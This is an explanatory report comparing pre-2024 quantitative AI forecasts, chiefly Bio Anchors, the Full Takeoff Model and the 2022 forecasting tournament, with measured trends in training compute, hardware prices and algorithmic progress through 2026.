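# Quantitative AI forecasts made before 2024, checked against 2023 to 2026

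## What was forecast before 2024 and how it can be checked

Quantitative AI forecasts predict in numbers how much computing power AI developers will use, what they will pay for it, how fast their methods will improve, and when machines will be able to do the work that people do. The two best-known examples from before 2024 are Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), whose model is called Bio Anchors, and Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which introduced the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Cotra also worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts answered many of the same questions without a model.

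None of the headline dates has arrived, so nobody can yet mark them right or wrong. But the dates rest on quantities that people can measure every year, and by late 2026 there are several years of measurements to compare with the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends this kind of check, using intermediate questions with clear answers. It cites a US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which regular scoring helped identify people and methods that did much better than the baseline.

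### Computing power and effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until its output fits the training data. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, but writers often use "FLOPs" for both the total and the speed. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective.

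At this scale it is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of 100, and growth of 0.5 OOM a year is about 3.2x a year. Forecasters switch between yearly multiples, OOMs and doubling times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth of training compute for leading language models since 2020 as 5x a year, 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The base-10 logarithm of a yearly multiple *g* gives OOMs a year, and log 2 divided by log *g* gives the doubling time in years. Cotra's assumption that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years means that it falls by a factor of 1.3, or 0.12 OOM, a year.

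Computing power is half of the story. Researchers also find better methods, so that a later model can match an earlier one with less computation. This is algorithmic progress, and forecasters fold it into a single quantity called effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Davidson breaks it down as

effective compute = algorithmic gain × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run.

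Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Five years later it spends 20 times as much money, and each dollar buys five times as much computation, so the new run uses 100 times as many operations, or 10^25 FLOP. Researchers have also found methods that need only a tenth of the computation for the same result, so matching the new run with 2020 methods would take 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute has grown a thousandfold, or 3 OOMs: 1.3 from spending, 0.7 from cheaper hardware and 1 from algorithms. Over five years, that averages 0.6 OOM, or about 4x, a year. Because the factors multiply, their OOMs add, so one can check each factor separately and see how much it contributed to the total.

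This arithmetic assumes that every improvement in method reduces the computation needed for a given ability. If 2020 methods could not have produced some ability with any amount of computation, no multiplier would describe the invention that supplied it. Davidson lists this among the framework's limitations.

### The forecasts

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, defined as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The model compares the amount of computation a developer could afford with several guesses at how much the training would require. Most of these guesses are based on biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs. Cotra reserved 10 percent of the probability for the case that all of the guesses were far too low, as Epoch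 AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about a 46 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Her own median was 2050, meaning even odds of arrival by that year, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040. Both figures appear in Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Part of the ten-year shift came from a change of target, so the 2020 and 2022 medians refer to slightly different events. Cotra had come to think that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough to bring about everything else.

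Davidson mainly wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His median answer was about three years. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year if they gave them priority. The model also gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, defined as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson compares that median with 2053 for Bio Anchors, which is the framework's output rather than Cotra's personal estimate of 2050. The framework gives a 46 percent probability by 2050, which puts its median slightly after that year.

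| Forecast | Made | Quantity forecast | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Bio Anchors | September 2020 | Year of transformative AI, from affordable and required compute | Median 2050 |
| Cotra, update | August 2022 | The same, with a lower bar for "transformative" | Median 2040 |
| Davidson, FTM | 2023 | Year of AGI; time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Median 2043; about 3 years |
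| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Answers to 172 questions, among them compute prices, training costs and benchmark scores | No single date; median superforecaster gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75% chance |

In May 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, released its *Direct Approach interactive model*. Like Bio Anchors, it includes investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but it leaves out the biology. Instead, it uses scaling laws, the measured regularities in how models improve with more compute and data, to bound the compute that a transformative model would need. In 2022 and again in 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers and asked them directly for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, reports the 2023 answers. From 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob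 Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standardised tests for models.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions predicts the quality of long-run forecasts. Its subjects included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

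The participants were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and experts. Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute on the tournament's questions about biological risk, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar and the Institute's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverse the two numbers. Williams is very probably right, because 89 superforecasters filled in the survey that preceded the tournament. The organisers recruited experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. This probably favoured people who already worried about such risks, and Williams warns against treating the biology experts as representative of their field.

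Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the next stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued again and resubmitted individual forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over the four months.

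Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers to the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The sample is small for the questions on computing power. Hadshar reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one, with too few AI specialists to analyse separately.

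### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a growing quantity can be wrong about its level, its growth rate, or both. Cotra's 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar buys was wrong about the level. She later concluded that the reference chip was out of date by a factor of two to three, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and that developers were getting about half of a chip's peak performance instead of a third. Together these corrections raise the estimate nearly tenfold. She did not change the rate of improvement. A level error stays the same factor over time, but it can still put a forecast off by years, since at Cotra's rate hardware takes about eight years to become ten times cheaper.

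Errors in forecast growth rates compound over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. At those rates, the forecast would be too low by a factor of three after one year and more than 200 after five. *Takeoff speeds update*, a rerun of Davidson's model on newer data, gives about 2.5x expected and 12x observed. Both sources show that growth was underestimated, but they differ on the expected and observed rates, so a score based on either is itself an estimate. A forecast can also start too low and grow too fast, and the two errors can cancel at one date, so a forecast that looks right in a single year may deserve little credit.

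Two figures can be compared only if they measure the same thing. The tournament's forecasts were based on a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's were based on the discounted price a large company pays. Hadshar attributes most of the gap between their figures for computation per dollar to this difference.

A forecast can be wrong because of an input error, which is a wrong value in a sound model, or a structural error, which means the model leaves out or misstates how something works. One way to separate them is to put measured values into the old model and run it again. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox did this with Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030 as the date for AGI. The rerun shows that the inputs matter a great deal, but it cannot show that the structure is sound, because 2030 has not come yet. Some structural gaps are visible without a rerun. Neither Cotra nor Davidson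 allowed for developers training their models for longer, and Davidson says his model omits training data and delays in deployment, among other things.

Many numbers inside these models are conditional and should not be scored as predictions. Cotra's spending path starts at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025 and assumes that companies have an incentive to build a transformative model. If they see no such incentive and spend less, the estimate of what they would have spent may still be correct. The tournament asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, so those forecasts can be checked against the actual cost. Other inputs cannot be checked directly. Davidson's training requirement is the amount of computation with which the experts of 2020 could have trained AGI, given two to five years to experiment, and nobody can run that test.

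Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, and got a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI and a 35 percent chance of it by 2070. When asked directly, the same group gave a median probability of 3.75 percent by 2070. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that they would have accepted the model's assumptions, so the 2090 date isn't anyone's actual forecast. But the direct answers are inconsistent with each other. The superforecasters gave 3.75 percent to transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as economic growth above 15 percent in some year, but only 3 percent to the same growth before 2100.

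Forecasts should also be scored against a simple baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of many people's answers raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. These results may not carry over to AI, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favors mechanical rules. The Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so a correct forecast of the price of computation is little reason to trust the same person's forecasts about 2050.

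### Who measures the outcomes

Most of the outcome data comes from Epoch AI, which tracks training compute, training costs, chip prices and data centers. Some of this data is recent. Epoch's *Our latest work* (2026) page includes an early November estimate of one chip supplier's third-quarter shipments. Developers often don't disclose the training compute of their leading models, so Epoch estimates it from evidence such as the hardware and the length of the run. Later evidence can change these estimates.

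Epoch also contributed to some of the forecasts. Its staff wrote the code for Davidson's model, and it produced the Direct Approach. This makes independent figures more valuable where they exist, though it is no reason to distrust Epoch's measurements. The accounts of listed companies provide independent figures for spending and revenue, but private companies disclose less and choose what to disclose.

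The usual source for measurements of AI ability is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. None of the forecasts in the table gave a number for it. Later forecasters have linked time horizons to computing power. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model that uses METR's horizons to set the effective compute needed for AI that can take over a company's programming.

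## How the two main models turn computing power into dates

Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) both estimate when a developer will be able to carry out a large enough training run. Each combines an estimate of how much computation is enough with a projection of how much a developer will have. Bio Anchors bases its projection on trends that don't depend on what AI can do by then. In the FTM, AI that can already do part of the work speeds up research and attracts investment, so each training run helps make a larger one possible.

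### How much computation the training needs

Bio Anchors starts by estimating how many operations it would have taken to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, but Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI explains, there is no single obvious way to say how much computation "trained" the brain, so Cotra used six answers, which are the biological anchors of the title.

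The three neural network anchors got most of the weight. They describe a network that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain and otherwise resembles the large networks of 2020. For these anchors, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of running that corresponds to one second of human thought. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model has to run before it gets one useful piece of feedback. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback, or data points, that a model of that size needs. K and α come from experiments on smaller networks. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

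Cotra's central value for F was 10^16, ten times the central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Cotra then derived P from F. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input, and Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 of these passes a second would be enough. That rate is consistent with how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Together, the two ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra used a distribution centered on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

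The horizon length was the biggest source of uncertainty. Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback at every word, and Cotra expected networks trained on such short horizons to automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of paid work, such as customer service calls. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, and each data point might also take years of subjective time. Since H multiplies everything else, going from one second to a few years raises the requirement by about eight OOMs.

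For example, the short-horizon anchor has an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, and Cotra's median was about 22 trillion data points. Multiplying these by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to that anchor's median of 10^31.

The other three anchors take their numbers more directly from biology:

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
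|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one human brain as it grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, intermediate feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
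| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

Each anchor is a probability distribution around its median. Cotra took a weighted average of the six, which together received 90 percent of the probability. She also moved some weight away from amounts of computing power close to what developers had already used, since those training runs had not produced transformative AI. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and Cotra spent most of her time on it and comparatively little on the trends that turn it into dates.

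### When a developer can afford it

Once there is a requirement, the model compares it with what money can buy. Transformative AI is affordable in year Y if

R × 2^(−(Y − 2020)/h) ≤ S(Y) × D(Y)

R is the requirement with 2020 methods, and h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve it. S(Y) is the amount in dollars a developer will spend on computation for the largest training run, and D(Y) is the number of operations a dollar buys. The left side stops falling when it reaches the limit in the last column of the table.

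Cotra's 2020 inputs were:

- **Operations per dollar:** 10^17 in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 in 2025. The ceiling is 10^24.
- **Spending on the largest run:** $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it approaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. From then on it grows with that economy, at 3 percent a year. Cotra took the cap from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
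- **Algorithmic progress:** the requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

Cotra used longer halving times than her main source, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She lengthened this figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she says there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

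Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the median requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. By 2025, better algorithms have lowered it to 5 × 10^33, but the developer's $1 billion buys only 4 × 10^26 operations, which is seven OOMs too few. By 2040, the requirement has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, 3 × 10^31, the lowest the model allows. Spending has reached about $180 billion and a dollar buys 2.6 × 10^19 operations, for a total of about 5 × 10^30, so the developer is still short by a factor of six. Algorithms can't lower the requirement further and spending is close to its cap, so almost all of the remaining progress has to come from cheaper hardware, at 0.12 OOM a year. The developer can afford the required computation in about 2046.

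For the long-horizon and evolution anchors, the gap closes by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until about 2040, then more slowly in two steps. The rate drops to about 0.3 once spending nears its cap, and to about 0.13 when algorithmic progress reaches its limit, around 2047 for the long-horizon anchor and 2053 for the evolution anchor. After that, each additional order of magnitude of required compute delays the forecast date by more than seven years.

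Repeating the calculation for every possible requirement turns the distribution over FLOP into a distribution over years. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10 percent chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 percent chance by 2100. These figures do not account for whether a developer then trains the model.

Each version of the calculation uses a probability distribution for the computing requirement but single values for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic halving times. The spread of dates from 2031 to 2100 and beyond therefore reflects uncertainty about brains, horizons and evolution, but not about these trends. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions alongside the best guess, but did not assign them probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates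 AI systems, objected that using single values for the trends made the model overconfident.

### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal probabilities for transformative AI: 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Two years earlier she had given 15 percent by 2036, so her odds for that year had tripled. The 2022 figures were overall judgments rather than results from a new run of the spreadsheet, and she expected them to be volatile.

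The biggest change was to lower the bar for transformative AI from a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does to one that could automate most machine-learning research. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, a model that made their field ten times faster would cut that to about one year, so automating machine-learning research is the milestone that matters. It is also easier to reach, because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them.

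The lower bar also shortened the horizon. Cotra's earlier median for H was several subjective hours, mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently and would need long practice episodes to be trained to do so. She had since seen little evidence that such training needed less computing power than she had supposed. But a model that writes machine-learning code can do without that training, because it has a huge supply of code to learn from and the work gives quick feedback. Cotra therefore gave substantial weight to a new anchor, in which a language model simply grows to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 subjective seconds for the old short-horizon anchor.

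The update also changed the supply side. Cotra corrected the 2020 figure for operations per dollar and no longer thought simple trend lines were adequate for research and spending. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and algorithms, and AI might do some of the research. Cotra credited Davidson's work for developing this point, so the 2022 median already reflects some of the reasoning behind the FTM.

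Some evidence pointed to later dates. Companies had been slower to turn language models into useful products than Cotra had expected. And the 2022 Chinchilla study, by researchers at DeepMind, had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, which means an exponent of 1 instead of 0.8. Bio Anchors bases the number of parameters on the brain, so a model of that size now needs more data, which raises the computing requirement. Chinchilla had shown developers how to get better results from the same computation, so to several readers it seemed perverse to respond by expecting transformative AI later. Their objection is a good one if the target is a given level of performance. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the target is a network with as many parameters as the formula assigns to a brain, and if the brain's balance of size and experience is close to the best one.

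Readers also noticed that the new probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for long. She argued that if spending tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, further increases would be hard to finance, and each additional year would add less computation. She acknowledged that she was not sure exactly how this would work out.

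### From effective compute to automated tasks

Davidson kept the training requirement but made the supply of computation respond to AI's own progress. In each time step, the model multiplies the gain from better algorithms, which Davidson calls software, by FLOP per dollar and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. It converts the result, called effective compute, into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess version, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20 percent of tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them. The ratio between the two amounts, here 4 orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap, which measures how much harder it is to build AI that can perform all the tasks than AI that can perform 20 percent of them.

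The tasks are small pieces of work, such as writing a function or choosing how to fix a leaking pipe. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. If AI can perform half of all tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, it cannot replace the people who do them. The headline milestones, 20 percent and 100 percent automation, require both the ability and enough chips, but they don't require companies to have put the AI to work.

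Davidson acknowledged that his evidence for the size of the gap was thin. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he reasoned that a system trained with 300 times as much effective compute as the best models of the time would probably still fall short of 20 percent automation. If full automation requires 10^36, the gap is at most about 9 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. A brain ten times larger would gain about 120 IQ points, which seemed more than enough to cross the gap, and training a model ten times larger might take 100 times the computation, which suggests a gap of 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson settled on 4, with anything from 1 to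 8 plausible.

### Wake-up and human investment

Davidson thought that AI investment in 2023, in the tens of billions of dollars, was tiny compared with what pre-AGI systems could earn. His model assumes that investors grasp AI's economic potential at a single point, called wake-up, when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. According to a review by Astral Codex Ten, this happens around 2034 in the median scenario. Spending on training and research follows recent trends before wake-up and grows faster afterwards. The model does not represent what any investor stands to gain, and Davidson called its assumptions about investment "hacky".

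Davidson estimated how much hardware and software had improved with each doubling of cumulative research spending. Each doubling of spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling for software came with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The software estimate depends on how fast algorithms had been improving. Most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI. He noted that a faster rate would make AGI arrive two to five years sooner.

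The seemingly enormous hardware return takes time to have an effect. After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows by about 17 percent a year instead of 4. If cumulative spending grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double in less than ten months. But the cumulative total includes decades of earlier spending, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10 percent. At first, FLOP per dollar therefore still doubles only about every three years.

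After wake-up, and before counting any work by AI, the components of the largest training run grow like this:

| Component | Growth after wake-up | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years, then faster | 0.10, rising |
| World spending on computation | Doubles about every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Share of the world's AI computation in the largest run | Doubles about every year until it reaches a cap | 0.31, then 0 |

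Davidson says the last component grows roughly threefold a year, but the 72 percent rate he gives beside it is a doubling under his convention for growth rates. A doubling also fits his totals better. Those are about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips.

Dividing the gap by the average speed gives a simple estimate of the time from 20 to 100 percent automation. If the gap is 4 OOMs and the average speed is 0.5 OOM a year, the crossing takes 8 years. Small gaps close faster than this average because a developer can quickly cover about 1 OOM by using a larger share of existing chips. A gap of 2 OOMs would therefore take only two or three years, while anything beyond that has to come from slower growth in software, hardware and total spending.

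### What AI adds to its own progress

The toy estimate assumes that nobody uses the new systems for anything. The FTM drops this assumption by using production functions with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a standard tool from economics that describes how far more of one input can make up for less of another. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three of these functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, human labor, effective compute and the current level of automation. At each time step, their output determines how much capital, computation and automation are available in the next.

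Suppose that AI automates a share *x* of tasks. People can now concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*), provided that AI at least keeps up on its own share. If AI then does far more of its tasks than people ever did, output rises further, but the human tasks increasingly hold it back. With unlimited AI labor, the total gain is

[1/(1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks therefore raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them raises it by a factor of 2 to 8. At 75 percent the range is 4 to 64. Most of the acceleration thus comes late, when people have only a few tasks left.

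The same formula applies to research, with "output" meaning research done per year. Equipment also limits output, since neither people nor AI can replace machines. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equipment is the chips used for experiments. In the FTM, research is also somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20 percent of all work might already do 40 percent of research tasks.

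Davidson gave a rough calculation of how strong the feedback could become, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time of AGI, the easy discoveries have been made, and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just spent four months on a training run of 10^32 FLOP could use a tenth of the same computers to run 100 million AGIs, each working at the speed of one person. They would double software efficiency in about a month. The calculation also assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without slowing one another down. In the FTM, a separate penalty reduces the benefit of adding researchers, and if it is severe enough,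 the acceleration largely disappears.

Higher GDP also means more money for training. Spending on the largest run is a share of the world economy, so if AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 percent, that spending grows 4 percentage points faster.

### From eight years to three

The full simulation, the FTM, includes delays and bottlenecks in human research that the toy model ignores, and these lengthen the transition to about 12 years. Automation then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5, to 5 years.

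| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median | 3 |

The last figure comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 draws. Davidson specified a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each input, and the draws fall between the extremes. Some inputs are correlated. For example, if AGI is hard to train, the gap is also likely to be wide.

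Two features of the draws account for the drop from 5 years to 3. First, the program redraws any combination that implies AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, because Davidson considered this false for the AI of the time. This removes many large gaps, because a low requirement and a large gap together put 20 percent automation in the past. The median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3, and the median crossing time falls to about 4 years. Second, in some draws research is much easier to automate than other work, which accounts for the remaining year.

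One simulation in ten gives less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gives more than 12. Davidson's own median was also 3 years, but his range was wider, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 20. He thought that ability might jump abruptly and that the model understated practical delays.

### Why the FTM gives an earlier date

Open Philanthropy attributes the ten years between the FTM's median of 2043 and the Bio Anchors median of 2053 to changes on the supply side, since the FTM takes its training requirement from the Bio Anchors distribution, with two adjustments. Davidson moved the distribution up by one order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI, and this delays the median. He also cut the chance that training needs more computation than evolution from 10 percent to 4 percent, which brings the median slightly forward.

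AI's help with research and economic growth has the largest effect, about six years, and spending accounts for about two more. In Bio Anchors, the budget for the largest run grows by only 3 percent a year once it reaches about $200 billion, while in the FTM it keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches 1 percent of world GDP.

In the FTM, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could train AGI with 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies, far more than research could use. Davidson estimated that using this surplus could cut the necessary training run by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including this effect shortened his best-guess timeline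 by about five years. Added separately, the three effects come to more than ten years because they overlap and because other parts of the FTM cause delays.

A comparison at fixed requirements shows that the difference between the models grows as AGI gets harder:

| Training requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors: transformative AI | FTM: full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
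| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

For a given compute requirement, a wider gap makes the transition longer but ends it earlier. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude means that AI can do a fifth of all work at 10^30 FLOP, so it starts to speed up research sooner. With a narrow gap, people do nearly all the research until shortly before AGI.

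With slightly different settings, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for the transition. A review on Astral Codex Ten raised a more basic worry, that forecasters with many adjustable inputs tend to revise them until the date looks reasonable. The Full Takeoff Model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, and its 2043 date was close to what people in the field already believed. The reviewer was less suspicious of the three-year transition because there was no popular answer to match.

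Davidson tested the inputs one at a time, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training requirement had the most influence on the length of the transition, followed by the effective FLOP gap. When he lowered the requirement's median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP and reran the simulations, the median year for AGI moved from 2043 to 2034 and the transition shortened to 1.7 years.

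## Computing power in the largest training runs

Davidson's dates depend most on the training requirement, which nobody can measure. But outsiders have enough evidence to estimate the other quantity in the comparison, the computation developers use to train their largest models.

### The record since GPT-3

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Mid-2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Published by OpenAI |
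| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and length of the run |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time on 100,000 chips |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Perhaps 10^27 | Rough calculation from the number of chips |

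Epoch AI estimated from the hardware and the length of the run that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is an Nvidia GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, and can perform up to 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At full speed, 25,000 of them would complete about 6 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, and Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to about a third of full speed.

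When developers reveal neither their hardware nor the amount of data they used, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To test the method, its researchers hid the true value for one model at a time and estimated it from the rest. They were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. They don't apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is little more than an informed guess, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, estimates labeled "confident" should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10, and "speculative" ones within 30.

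Errors of this size affect growth rates less than levels. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 1,600-fold in five years, or 4.3x a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the rate is still between 3.4x and 5.3x. Epoch AI reports growth of 5x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x, based on a trend through the five largest language models at each date. Starting from GPT-3 gives slower growth because it was far ahead of most language models of its time.

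### GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and many people expected GPT-5 to take roughly 100 times as much as GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took only about three times as much as GPT-4, and GPT-5, released that August, took less than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI had found cheaper gains in post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to reason and follow instructions after it has learned to predict large amounts of text. Scaling up post-training would have taken more time, and competitors were close behind.

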